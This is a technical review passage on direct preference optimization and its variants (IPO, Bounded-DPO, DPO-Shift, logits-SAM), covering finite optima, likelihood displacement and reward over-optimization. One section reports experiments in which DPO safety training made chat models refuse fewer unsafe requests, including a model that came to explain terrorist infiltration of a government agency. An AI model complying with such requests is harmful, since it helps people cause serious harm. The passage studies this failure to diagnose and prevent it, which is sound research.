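Statisticians who study paired comparisons met this problem long before language models existed. In a directed graph of wins, an arrow runs from A to B whenever A has beaten B at least once. Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 proved that a finite Bradley–Terry estimate exists, and is unique up to a constant, exactly when arrows lead from every answer to every other, possibly through intermediate answers. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) calls such a graph strongly connected. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that it isn't enough for comparisons to link all the answers, because the direction of the wins matters.

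To see why, suppose that no answer in some group ever lost to an answer outside it. Raising every score in the group by the same amount leaves comparisons within the group unchanged and improves the fit to every comparison with outsiders. The loss therefore keeps falling as the scores rise, or stays flat if the group was never compared with outsiders. If instead the graph is strongly connected, any change that doesn't shift all scores equally raises some answers the most, and at least one of these must have lost to an answer that rose less. The fit to that comparison gets worse without limit as the change grows, so the loss eventually rises in every such direction and has a minimum.

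Every answer must therefore win at least once and lose at least once. The chain and the star of nine comparisons described earlier always violate the condition if each pair is labelled once, whatever the labels are. Labelling all 45 pairs of ten answers from one consistent ranking also violates it, because the top answer never loses. Three contradictory labels (A over B, B over C, C over A) satisfy the condition, and by symmetry the optimum is then the reference policy. So a finite optimum requires annotators who disagree or contradict themselves. Xu and colleagues' online stage has only one judged pair per prompt, so it always violates the condition. In such cases, some estimated win probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, as Butler and Whelan explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

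Data with many annotators per prompt look better. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, found that 1,320 of the 1,399 preference profiles in OpenAI's CoVal dataset satisfy the condition. A profile here is a collection of several people's comparisons of the same answers. For these profiles DPO has exactly one optimum,

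π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · u(y)^(1/β),

where u(y) = e^(r(y)) is the answer's fitted Bradley–Terry strength. If every pair has been compared but the graph is not strongly connected, Holliday and colleagues extend the rule by giving all probability to the top strongly connected group, which may be a single unbeaten answer.

They also test the rule against axioms from voting theory. DPO satisfies monotonicity at every β, so extra support for an answer never lowers its probability. Nash learning from human feedback, a rival method that seeks a policy no other policy can beat, violates monotonicity when its KL coefficient is too small. Training on two datasets in either order gives DPO the same final optimum, provided that the second stage uses the first stage's result as its reference, because each stage multiplies the policy by its own factor. However, DPO violates two axioms about adding annotators,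 while a rule that counts pairwise wins satisfies both. The analysis leaves out semantic connections between answers, so it covers how DPO combines votes but not how a network generalizes from them.

### Disjoint pairs and answers nobody compared

Fisch and colleagues analyse the opposite extreme, in which no answer appears in more than one pair and each answer has its own score. Their proposition is that every global minimizer of the DPO loss sends the odds ratio between preferred and rejected answers to infinity, for any β > 0.

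The proof is short. With n pairs, the loss is the average of log(1 + e^(−βm_i)), and each term is positive. Since the pairs share no answers, one can raise all the preferred scores and lower all the rejected ones at once, which brings every term as close to zero as desired. The infimum is therefore zero. If the average loss is ε, no single term exceeds nε, so

βm_i ≥ −log(e^(nε) − 1)

for every pair. As ε goes to zero, this bound goes to infinity. The odds ratio is e^(m_i), so it goes to infinity too. The argument uses nothing about β except that it is positive, so β does not regularize the optimum here. The "minimizer" is a limit in which every rejected answer has probability zero.

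That limit does not determine where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose the reference gives A 0.4, B 0.1 and the remaining 0.5 to answers nobody compared. One policy gives A 0.9 and B 10^(−6). Another gives A 0.0009 and B 10^(−9), and puts more than 99.9% on the uncompared answers. The odds of A against B are 900,000 to 1 under both policies, so they have the same DPO loss. Fisch and colleagues show that the loss approaches its infimum whenever the probabilities of the rejected answers go to zero and the preferred ones keep some positive probability, however small.

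This result describes which policies can minimize the loss, but training may not reach the bad ones. When the policy is a table with a separate score for each answer, gradient descent from the reference raises the preferred score as much as it lowers the rejected one and leaves uncompared scores unchanged. Nearly all the probability ends up on preferred answers. Training reaches the other minima only if something else influences it, such as features that the preferred and rejected answers share.

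*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss to keep the preferred answer's probability from collapsing. Its method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the policy's and the reference's probabilities, giving the reference weight ω. The mixture can't fall below ω·π_ref(y_l), so lowering the rejected answer's probability soon stops reducing the loss by much. For a single pair, as long as the loss stays below its starting value, the ratio of π(y_w) to the mixture must be at least π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l), so π(y_w) ≥ ω·π_ref(y_w). But the optimum still gives the preferred answer probability 1 at every β, so Bounded-DPO directs probability to the preferred answer without restoring the KL penalty.

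### IPO's finite target

Even a finite optimum can be extreme. If A beats B 80% of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by 4^10, or about a million. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that with only a few labels, a true 80% preference can easily appear as 100% in the data, which makes the factor infinite.

They trace the problem to the reward, which has no upper limit as a preference approaches certainty. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the probability that an answer beats one drawn from a fixed policy μ. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the margin in the target policy,

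m(y, y′) = [P(y beats μ) − P(y′ beats μ)] / β,

can never exceed 1/β. To learn it from labels, IPO regresses the margin on the recorded vote, with target 1/β if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. Each pair enters in both orders and contributes (m − 1/β)² + m². Completing the square leaves, up to constants,

L_IPO = E[(m − 1/(2β))²].

At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which multiplies the odds by about 148. Above the target, the gradient reverses and shrinks the margin. If people disagree about a pair, the positive and negative targets average out. The table compares the optimum for two answers at β = 0.1.

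| Share of votes for A | DPO margin, (1/β) · log odds | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no finite value | 5.0 |

When votes are nearly even, the DPO margin is four times the IPO margin, so the same β pulls the policy more strongly towards the reference in IPO. Comparisons at equal β therefore do not hold the strength of that pull constant.

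Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on three answers, with one label per pair and all labels consistent with a single ranking. Over 18,000 steps, DPO converged to the top answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as β grew. In Holliday and colleagues' formula for the IPO optimum, each pairwise win adds the same finite amount to an answer's log-ratio when annotators rank all the answers. With one annotator, a uniform reference and β = 1, IPO gives the three answers probabilities of about 45%, 32% and 23%, whereas DPO puts all the probability on the top answer.

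IPO's finite target has two drawbacks. With one label per pair, a near-tie gets the same 5-nat target as an obvious choice, and *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for amplifying the signal on hard pairs while damping it on easy ones. The target is also relative to the reference model, so a model at IPO's optimum ranks a pair correctly only if the added margin exceeds any initial bias the reference has toward the rejected response, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows.

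IPO also doesn't constrain answers that nobody compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers, only two of which appear in the data. The loss has infinitely many minima in this case, because it fixes the ratio of those two answers' probabilities and leaves the third free. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism, that controlling the ratio within a pair doesn't keep the policy near the reference.

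### Distilling a reward model

On one-label data, the reward model in RLHF has the same infinite optimum as DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice it underfits, which keeps the final policy near the reference, and that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. Fisch and colleagues bring the reward model back without reinforcement learning. They train a model r̂ and then fit the policy to differences between its scores, minimizing

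E[(r̂(y_1) − r̂(y_2) − β·m(y_1, y_2))²].

These pairs need no human labels, so developers can generate as many as they like. If the pairs cover all possible answers and the scores are finite, the loss reaches zero only when the implicit reward equals r̂ up to a constant for each prompt. The policy is then the target policy for r̂. Up to a factor of two in β, IPO is the special case that scores each preferred answer 1 and each rejected answer 0.

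The guarantee applies to r̂, though, not to the true reward. A flexible reward model trained to convergence on one label per pair would also have unbounded scores. Developers still have to decide when to stop training it, but they can regularize and test it separately, before it affects the policy.

Since any single reward model may be wrong, Fisch and colleagues also optimize against the worst case in a set of plausible ones. In practice this adds a penalty γ·KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference's answers instead of the policy's. The same penalty works with the DPO loss. It becomes infinite if any answer that the reference might give loses all its probability, so it restores a finite optimum and also constrains uncompared answers. For the single comparison above, the optimum satisfies

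β·σ(−βm) = γ·(σ(m) − ½).

At β = γ = 0.1, the margin settles at about 2.65, or odds of 14 to 1. In experiments, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. Other fixes change the divergence used in the penalty, for example to the chi-squared divergence.

### Are DPO and RLHF equivalent only conditionally?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, see the fault in DPO's derivation. Write δ for log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), the policy's own preference without subtracting the reference's. The target policy satisfies

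δ* = δ_ref + [r(y_w) − r(y_l)] / β.

If the reference favours the rejected answer strongly enough, δ* is negative, and the policy that RLHF aims for still favours the rejected answer. They prove that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if this happens for no pair in the dataset.

For a counterexample, suppose the reference makes B 1,000 times as likely as A, people prefer A three times in four, and β = 1. The RLHF target triples A's odds, which leaves B 333 times as likely. A policy that multiplies A's odds by 100 has a lower DPO loss than the target on pairs labelled in favour of A, but it still makes B ten times as likely as A. Yang and colleagues call such policies an undesirable solution space and argue that training can get stuck there as the gradient shrinks.

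The example is right, but the theorem isn't. Its proof establishes equivalence using labels at their true frequencies, here 75% for A and 25% for B, but refutes it using only labels for A. With labels at the true frequencies, the loss as a function of m is the same as in the first two-answer example, which had the same frequencies, and its minimum is at m = log 3 whatever the reference favours. DPO then reaches the RLHF target, including its wrong ranking. With labels only for A, raising m always lowers the loss, so DPO overshoots the target even when the reference already favours A.

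Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF with the fitted reward share the same optimum whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimizer, even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for annotators with different preferences, and notes that the shared optimum generally doesn't maximize average utility minus the KL penalty.

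Yang and colleagues report that the target policy favours the rejected answer in 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The standard deviation of δ_ref was 46.7 nats, while the reward term added only 0.20 on average. The reward scores were probably on a different scale, because 0.20 at β = 0.1 is a reward gap of 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would mean that people were almost evenly split on a typical pair. For whole answers, δ_ref also depends heavily on length, so a rate near 50% isn't surprising. Still, with a spread this wide, IPO's 5-nat target would also leave most of these rankings wrong.

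Their repair, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a positive δ. After an approximation, the loss becomes

−log σ(β·m − γ·[1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)]).

This shifts the logistic curve, so the gradient stays strong for longer. The loss still falls as m grows, so one-label data still has no finite optimum. The formula is also hard to apply as written. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10^(−60), so the shift would be enormous and every pair would keep a weight of one, which amounts to removing the weighting. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing it could make a model degenerate, so the experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities.

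The method did help in those experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers with a baseline's and corrects for length, CPO had a win rate of 26.6%, DPO 25.1% and IPO 20.4%, so IPO's finite target did not guarantee a better model. Yang and colleagues then built worse reference models by fine-tuning on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. With these references and a newer judge, CPO's win rates were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%, while DPO's were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. The worse references also hurt CPO, which had a win rate of 34.0% with the same judge when it started from the ordinary reference. These results support pushing harder when the reference is poor, and they don't depend on the equivalence theorem.

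### Testing the case for ordinary safeguards

Defenders of DPO can reply that, in practice, training runs are finite and the model is not a table of scores. Bounded parameters, early stopping and repeated labels all keep the margin finite, but it may still be far from the target.

Under a bound, the optimum for a pair with only one label lies on the boundary at every β. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that the DPO and RLHF optima can differ when the policy is constrained. They checked this on three answers by adding the same penalty on the size of the policy's probabilities to both objectives. The two trained policies nearly coincided without the penalty, and the distance between them grew considerably as the penalty increased.

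Early stopping has a similar weakness. In the one-label example at β = 0.1, the margin reaches the right value for a true 60% preference at t = 91, for 80% at t = 439, and for 95% at t = 2,094. A single label isn't enough to tell which case applies, so any common stopping time is too late for some pairs and too early for others.

Repeated labels do address the cause, but many may be needed. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the chance that no finite estimate exists for several answers to one prompt. If comparisons connect all k answers, each compared pair has at least L labels and no answer beats another with probability above p, the chance is at most k(k − 1)·p^L. For ten answers and p = 0.8, bringing this bound below 5% takes 34 labels per pair, or 1,530 in total if annotators compare all 45 pairs. The bound is conservative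 because it requires wins in both directions within every compared pair, while Ford's condition can also be met through longer loops of wins. Even a finite estimate can be far off. If A wins nine of ten comparisons when its true rate is 80%, the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by 9^10, about 3.5 billion, instead of 4^10, about a million.

The reply is more convincing when it relies on shared parameters. If DPO is treated as logistic regression, the optimum is finite unless the parameters can move in some direction without lowering any pair's margin. Such a direction is unlikely with few features and many noisy labels, because similar prompts with opposite labels act as repeated labels. Fisch and colleagues counter that language models have far more parameters than there are preference pairs, and so can probably fit every label. Training for a single pass over the prompts, as Xu and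 colleagues did, may stop well before the model fits every label.

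## The view that shared parameters are at fault

Shared parameters can help to keep DPO's optimum finite, but they also let a training step on one pair change the probability of every other answer, including answers that appear in no pair. On this view, DPO goes wrong because widening the margin between two answers can lower the probability of both. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. The loss permits this because it depends only on the margin, but that alone doesn't explain why gradient descent would lead to it.

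### Three answers with and without shared features

Start with a plain table in which A, B and C each have their own score and people prefer A to B. A descent step raises A's score by some amount t, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's alone. The new probability of A is

π(A)·e^t / [π(A)·e^t + π(B)·e^(−t) + π(C)].

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^t shows that this fraction grows with t from any starting point. If all three answers start at a probability of 0.33, a step that raises the margin by 1 lifts A to 0.51 and lowers C to 0.31. A single pair in a plain table therefore cannot cause displacement.

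Now let the answers share two features, with A = (1, 0), B = (1, −1) and C = (0, 3). The policy is log-linear, so an answer's score is θ·ψ. Training starts at θ = 0, where the three answers are equally likely. The DPO gradient for this pair always points along A − B = (0, 1). A unit step in that direction has the following effect.

| Answer | Score after the step | Probability before | Probability after |
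|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| B (rejected) | −1 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| C (in no pair) | 3 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The margin has risen by 1, and at β = 1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, but A has lost six sevenths of its probability. A and B have the same first feature, so they differ only in the second, and C has more of that feature than either.

This failure can also occur when the optimum is finite. IPO also moves along A − B, but stops at a finite margin. At β = 0.1 that margin is 5, and when IPO reaches it, A's probability is about 3 × 10^(−7).

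Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give the general condition for one small step. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answer's probability then changes in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l.

The preferred answer's log-probability falls when the inner product of the two answers' gradients exceeds the squared length of the preferred answer's gradient. In the plain table, the squared length minus the inner product equals 1 − π(A) + π(B), which is always positive. In the feature example, this difference starts at 5/9 − 11/9 = −2/3. Jian and colleagues tracked it while training a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The preferred answers' log-probability rose slowly and then fell as the difference went from positive to negative. So a preferred answer whose log-probability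 rises at the start of training may see it fall later.

They also state that when both answers lose probability, the rejected one loses more. This is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. Just after the unit step above, A's probability is falling twice as fast as B's because A has more probability left.

### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

The last layer of a language model works like the feature example. A token's score is the inner product of its unembedding with the hidden embedding, a vector that the network computes from the text so far. Razin and colleagues analyse gradient descent with very small steps, treating both kinds of vector as free parameters. For a single prompt with one-token answers, the preferred token's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

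W_w·W_l + Σ_z π(z)·W_z·(W_w − W_l),

where W is a token's unembedding and the sum runs over all other tokens z. The first term measures how similar the two tokens are. The sum measures how far the model's other likely tokens point along the difference between them, and the tokens that point most strongly that way gain the most. If two tokens are close in meaning, subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared meaning, and the direction that remains may have little to do with it.

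To test this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. They averaged the results over ten such runs. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and after its largest drop.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
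|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the preferred token, which Razin and colleagues call benign displacement. They call displacement catastrophic when some of the probability goes to tokens opposite in meaning to the preferred one, as happened when the two tokens had similar meanings. Replacing DPO with IPO or skipping the fine-tuning gave similar results. An experiment with one prompt and one token is much simpler than a real training run, but it shows that displacement can occur without long answers or many conflicting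 pairs.

For longer answers the hidden embeddings matter too. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the positions of each answer. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair as

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This score is Jian and colleagues' expression with hidden embeddings in place of gradients and the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall. Computing it takes only a forward pass over the data. The theorem behind it gives each pair of token positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2, but the score sets them all to 1 because most are positive in practice.

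The CHES score predicted displacement very well. Razin and colleagues trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with each subset drawn from a different part of the CHES ranking. The preferred answers' log-probability fell more on subsets with higher scores, and rose on the lowest-scoring pairs. Neither the edit distance between the answers nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the falls.

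Pairs also affect one another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single gradient step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of similar answers, and hardly affected unrelated ones. With pairs from many prompts, the gradients interfered with each other, and the paper suggests this interference as a cause of displacement. In an ordinary dataset, both sources probably contribute to displacement.

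### When safety training lowered refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests. Refusals counted as better than non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

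DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case where Gemma refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency before training, but complied afterward. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop in refusals, because nothing in the data rewarded being helpful.

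When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, refusal rates instead rose above their starting level. They used a version of the score that corrects for length, because the raw score tends to flag pairs whose rejected answer is longer. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred answers also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but raised them less than filtering did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

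Most pairs with high scores contained either two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. The result for pairs of refusals is stronger evidence of displacement. In a pair of non-refusals, the preferred answer is itself harmful, so refusal rates might have dropped even without displacement.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the training settings. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, repeated the Gemma experiment with a single epoch at a learning rate of 10^(−6). Refusals fell only from 80.5% to 77.0% on the training prompts and from 72.3% to 70.8% on the test prompts. All the reported test rates are multiples of 1/65, so the drop on the test prompts was probably one prompt.

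### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, concentrate on the half of the update that pushes the rejected answer down. Take a single softmax with a separate score for each answer, and lower log π(y_l) with a small gradient step of size ε. The rejected answer's score drops by ε, but the softmax's denominator also contributes to the gradient and raises every answer's score by ε times its probability. Likely answers therefore get the largest boost. After normalization, the log-probability of any other answer i changes by

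ε · [π(i) + π(y_l) − Σ_j π(j)²].

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. The most likely answer other than the rejected answer y_l always gains probability. Any other answer gains only if its probability plus that of y_l exceeds the sum of squares, which is less likely to hold when the distribution is peaked and y_l is unlikely. The table shows two cases with the same relative odds among the answers other than y_l.

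| Answer | Probability | Change (in ε) | Probability | Change (in ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.70 | +0.17 | 0.42 | +0.47 |
| Preferred | 0.20 | −0.33 | 0.12 | +0.16 |
| Another answer | 0.09 | −0.44 | 0.05 | +0.10 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −1.52 | 0.40 | −0.56 |

When the rejected answer has probability 0.01, reducing its probability also reduces that of every other answer except the most probable one. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If the rejected answer instead has probability 0.40, all the other answers become more probable.

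A full DPO step also pushes the preferred answer up, and in a single softmax the two contributions from the denominator cancel exactly, which is why the plain table showed no displacement. The contributions no longer cancel once two long answers have diverged, because the rejected answer's tokens then follow different text and receive only the downward push. Even so, if every context had its own table of scores, the preferred answer would only gain. The squeezing in the rejected answer's contexts can lower the preferred answer only if shared parameters carry it into the preferred answer's contexts. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes act on a real model.

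Their experiments show the expected pattern. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked many kinds of answer, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected ones. During DPO, the log-probabilities of all these answers fell. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. The log-probability of that string of tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The model now gave much more probability to its most likely next token, which can make it repeat itself.

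If unlikely rejected answers cause the problem, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO. Before DPO, this model had a 47% win rate against a model fine-tuned on preferred answers alone. After four epochs of DPO, its win rate was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six epochs, it was 67% and 54%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also lowers the probability of some answers.

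The displaced probability does not have to go to the most likely answer, although Jian and colleagues state a theorem that it mainly does. The feature example shows this if we add a fourth answer, D = (0, 0), and start A, B, C and D at probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. A small step along A − B then lowers the probability of every answer except C, including D, the most likely one. Where the probability ends up depends on the features as well as on the starting probabilities.

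### Large gradients and high curvature

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, attributes the strength of the downward push to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers on which the loss is already small. Their gradients remain disproportionately large and noisy. DPO's weighting should reduce the influence of such pairs, but it does so slowly when β is small.

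Luo and colleagues locate the effect in directions of high curvature. They study a softmax classifier with fixed features and track the residual, the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label. A gradient step that lowers the label's probability multiplies the residual's component along each eigenvector of the curvature matrix by about 1 + ημλ, where λ is the curvature in that direction, η is the step size and μ is the squared length of the feature vector, so the components with the highest curvature grow fastest.

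Luo and colleagues' remedy is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes the gradient at a point slightly shifted from the current one. With a shift of the right sign, the factor becomes 1 + ημ(λ − ρλ²), where ρ grows with the size of the shift, so the growth slows most where the curvature is highest. Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the computation per step. They use a variant called logits-SAM, which shifts only the output layer and adds 2–3% to training time.

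With Pythia-2.8B, logits-SAM raised DPO's win rate against the SFT model from 70.5% to 72.3% on dialogue and from 84.2% to 89.6% on summaries. With Mistral-7B, it raised the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 19.0% to 23.1%. In the safety experiment, the model refused 77.0% of the training prompts with plain DPO, 81.4% with logits-SAM, 84.6% with CHES filtering and 93.2% with both. But the method is sensitive to the size of the shift. Of the four sizes Luo and colleagues tried with Pythia, only one beat plain DPO on all their comparisons.

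### Weakening the rejected term

A more direct approach is to push the rejected answer down less. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor f slightly below 1. If the probabilities of both answers then fall by the same proportion, the loss goes up, whereas DPO's loss wouldn't change. With f above 1, the loss would go down, and at f = 1.05, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

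After one step, DPO-Shift leaves the preferred answer more likely than DPO does if g_w·g_l is positive, as it was for 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. The margin is usually smaller than under DPO. The preferred answer can still become less likely than it was before the step. In the feature example, A becomes more likely on the first step only if f is below 5/11, far from the values near 1 that the paper recommends.

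Bounded-DPO mixes the reference model's probability for the rejected answer into the policy's, so the push against that answer weakens as it becomes unlikely. With equal weights in the mixture, the first step in the feature example still lowers A's log-probability, but only by a twelfth as much as with DPO. Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answers, while Bounded-DPO raised it and kept the model close to the reference. In their main experiments, Bounded-DPO raised the overall IFEval score from 25.3 to 27.2 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.7 to 74.3 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each score comes from a single run.

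Jian and colleagues' Stable Preference Optimization is a bilevel method, which nests one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem is SFT, and the outer one is DPO with a penalty whenever ‖g_l‖ exceeds ‖g_w‖. The penalty makes sense because g_w·g_l can't exceed ‖g_w‖·‖g_l‖, so the preferred answer's probability cannot fall if its gradient is at least as long as the rejected answer's. Jian and colleagues report better reasoning accuracy than with DPO. In general, penalizing the length of a gradient requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model.

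*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence and looks for conditions that make the resulting training tractable and stable. The table lists the theorems' guarantees for the fixes described above.

| Fix | Guarantee | Limits of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded-DPO | The preferred answer keeps at least a fixed share of its reference probability | A single pair, and a loss that never rises |
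| DPO-Shift | The preferred answer ends up likelier than under DPO if the gradients overlap | One small step; the answer may still fall |
| Logits-SAM | A downward push moves less probability to the model's favourite | One small step on the rejected term alone, with fixed features |
| Stable Preference Optimization | The preferred answer doesn't fall if its gradient is at least as long as the rejected one's | One small step; the penalty encourages this condition but doesn't enforce it |
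| CHES filtering | None for the score itself | The score simplifies the theorem behind it |

Only the guarantee for Bounded-DPO covers a whole training run, and it weakens quickly with more data. With two pairs, the loss on one can rise to as much as twice its starting value while the average loss falls. At β = 0.1, the same argument gives a lower bound that is 3^10 (59,049) times smaller than with one pair.

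One-step results may also be a poor guide to a whole training run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether each half of the DPO update moved earlier checkpoints towards the final model's answers to held-out prompts. On prompts like those in training, most of this movement came from the upward push on preferred answers. On prompts from another dataset, the upward push contributed more early in training, and the downward push on rejected answers contributed more later. Removing the downward push early or the upward push late reduced win rates, even though each was then moving the model away from the final answers.

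Wang and colleagues therefore shift weight from the preferred to the rejected term as training goes on, which improved win rates on all three models they tested. This improvement is hard to reconcile with DPO-Shift's collapse at f = 1.05, unless the timing of the downward push matters as much as its strength.

### When displacement is harmless

Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because DPO often improves it. The DPO-Shift experiments support this. DPO-Shift left the preferred answers far more likely than DPO did but did not make the models noticeably better. On the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback test set, perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more likely, was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with f = 0.95. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation graded out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 after DPO and 6.44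 after DPO-Shift, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 after both.

Some displacement is even correct. The target policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for an answer by exp(r/β)/Z(x), so it lowers the probability of any preferred answer whose reward is below β·log Z(x). This can easily happen when both answers in a pair are worse than the reference policy's usual answers.

The feature example can also be read this way. Suppose the true reward is the second feature, so that A, B and C have rewards of 0, −1 and 3. At β = 1, the policy after the unit step is then exactly the target policy, and 94% is the correct probability for C. If C is in fact a bad answer, the same step makes the policy much worse, and we cannot tell which case applies from comparisons between A and B, however many there are. A single comparison in which A beats C would change the direction of the first step from (0,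 1) to (1, −2), and A's probability would rise.

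## The view that missing data is at fault

One comparison between A and C would have settled the last example. Without it, no better loss or optimizer could reveal whether C is a good answer. On the view that missing data is at fault, preference training usually has this problem. The data cover a tiny fraction of the answers a model could write, so many policies, including some very bad ones, can have exactly the same loss, and even perfect optimization could produce a bad one.

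### Quality that rises and then falls

The usual evidence for this view is over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label data for a proxy reward model, then checked whether the gold score kept rising as they optimized against the proxy. DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid over-optimization.

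In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. SLiC uses a hinge loss that is zero once β·m exceeds 1. GPT-4 Turbo judged the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

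Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. At small β, the largest models did best after a quarter of the single training epoch, then got worse while the divergence kept growing. A quarter of the epoch is about 180 steps with batches of 128 pairs, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150, so quality peaked almost as soon as warmup ended. This timing is rough because each run had only a few checkpoints. A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evidence is convincing mainly because the same pattern appeared across losses and model sizes.

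The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other two losses did, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimization, which supports the view that the loss function is partly the cause. But within each model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs predicted the summaries' win rate.

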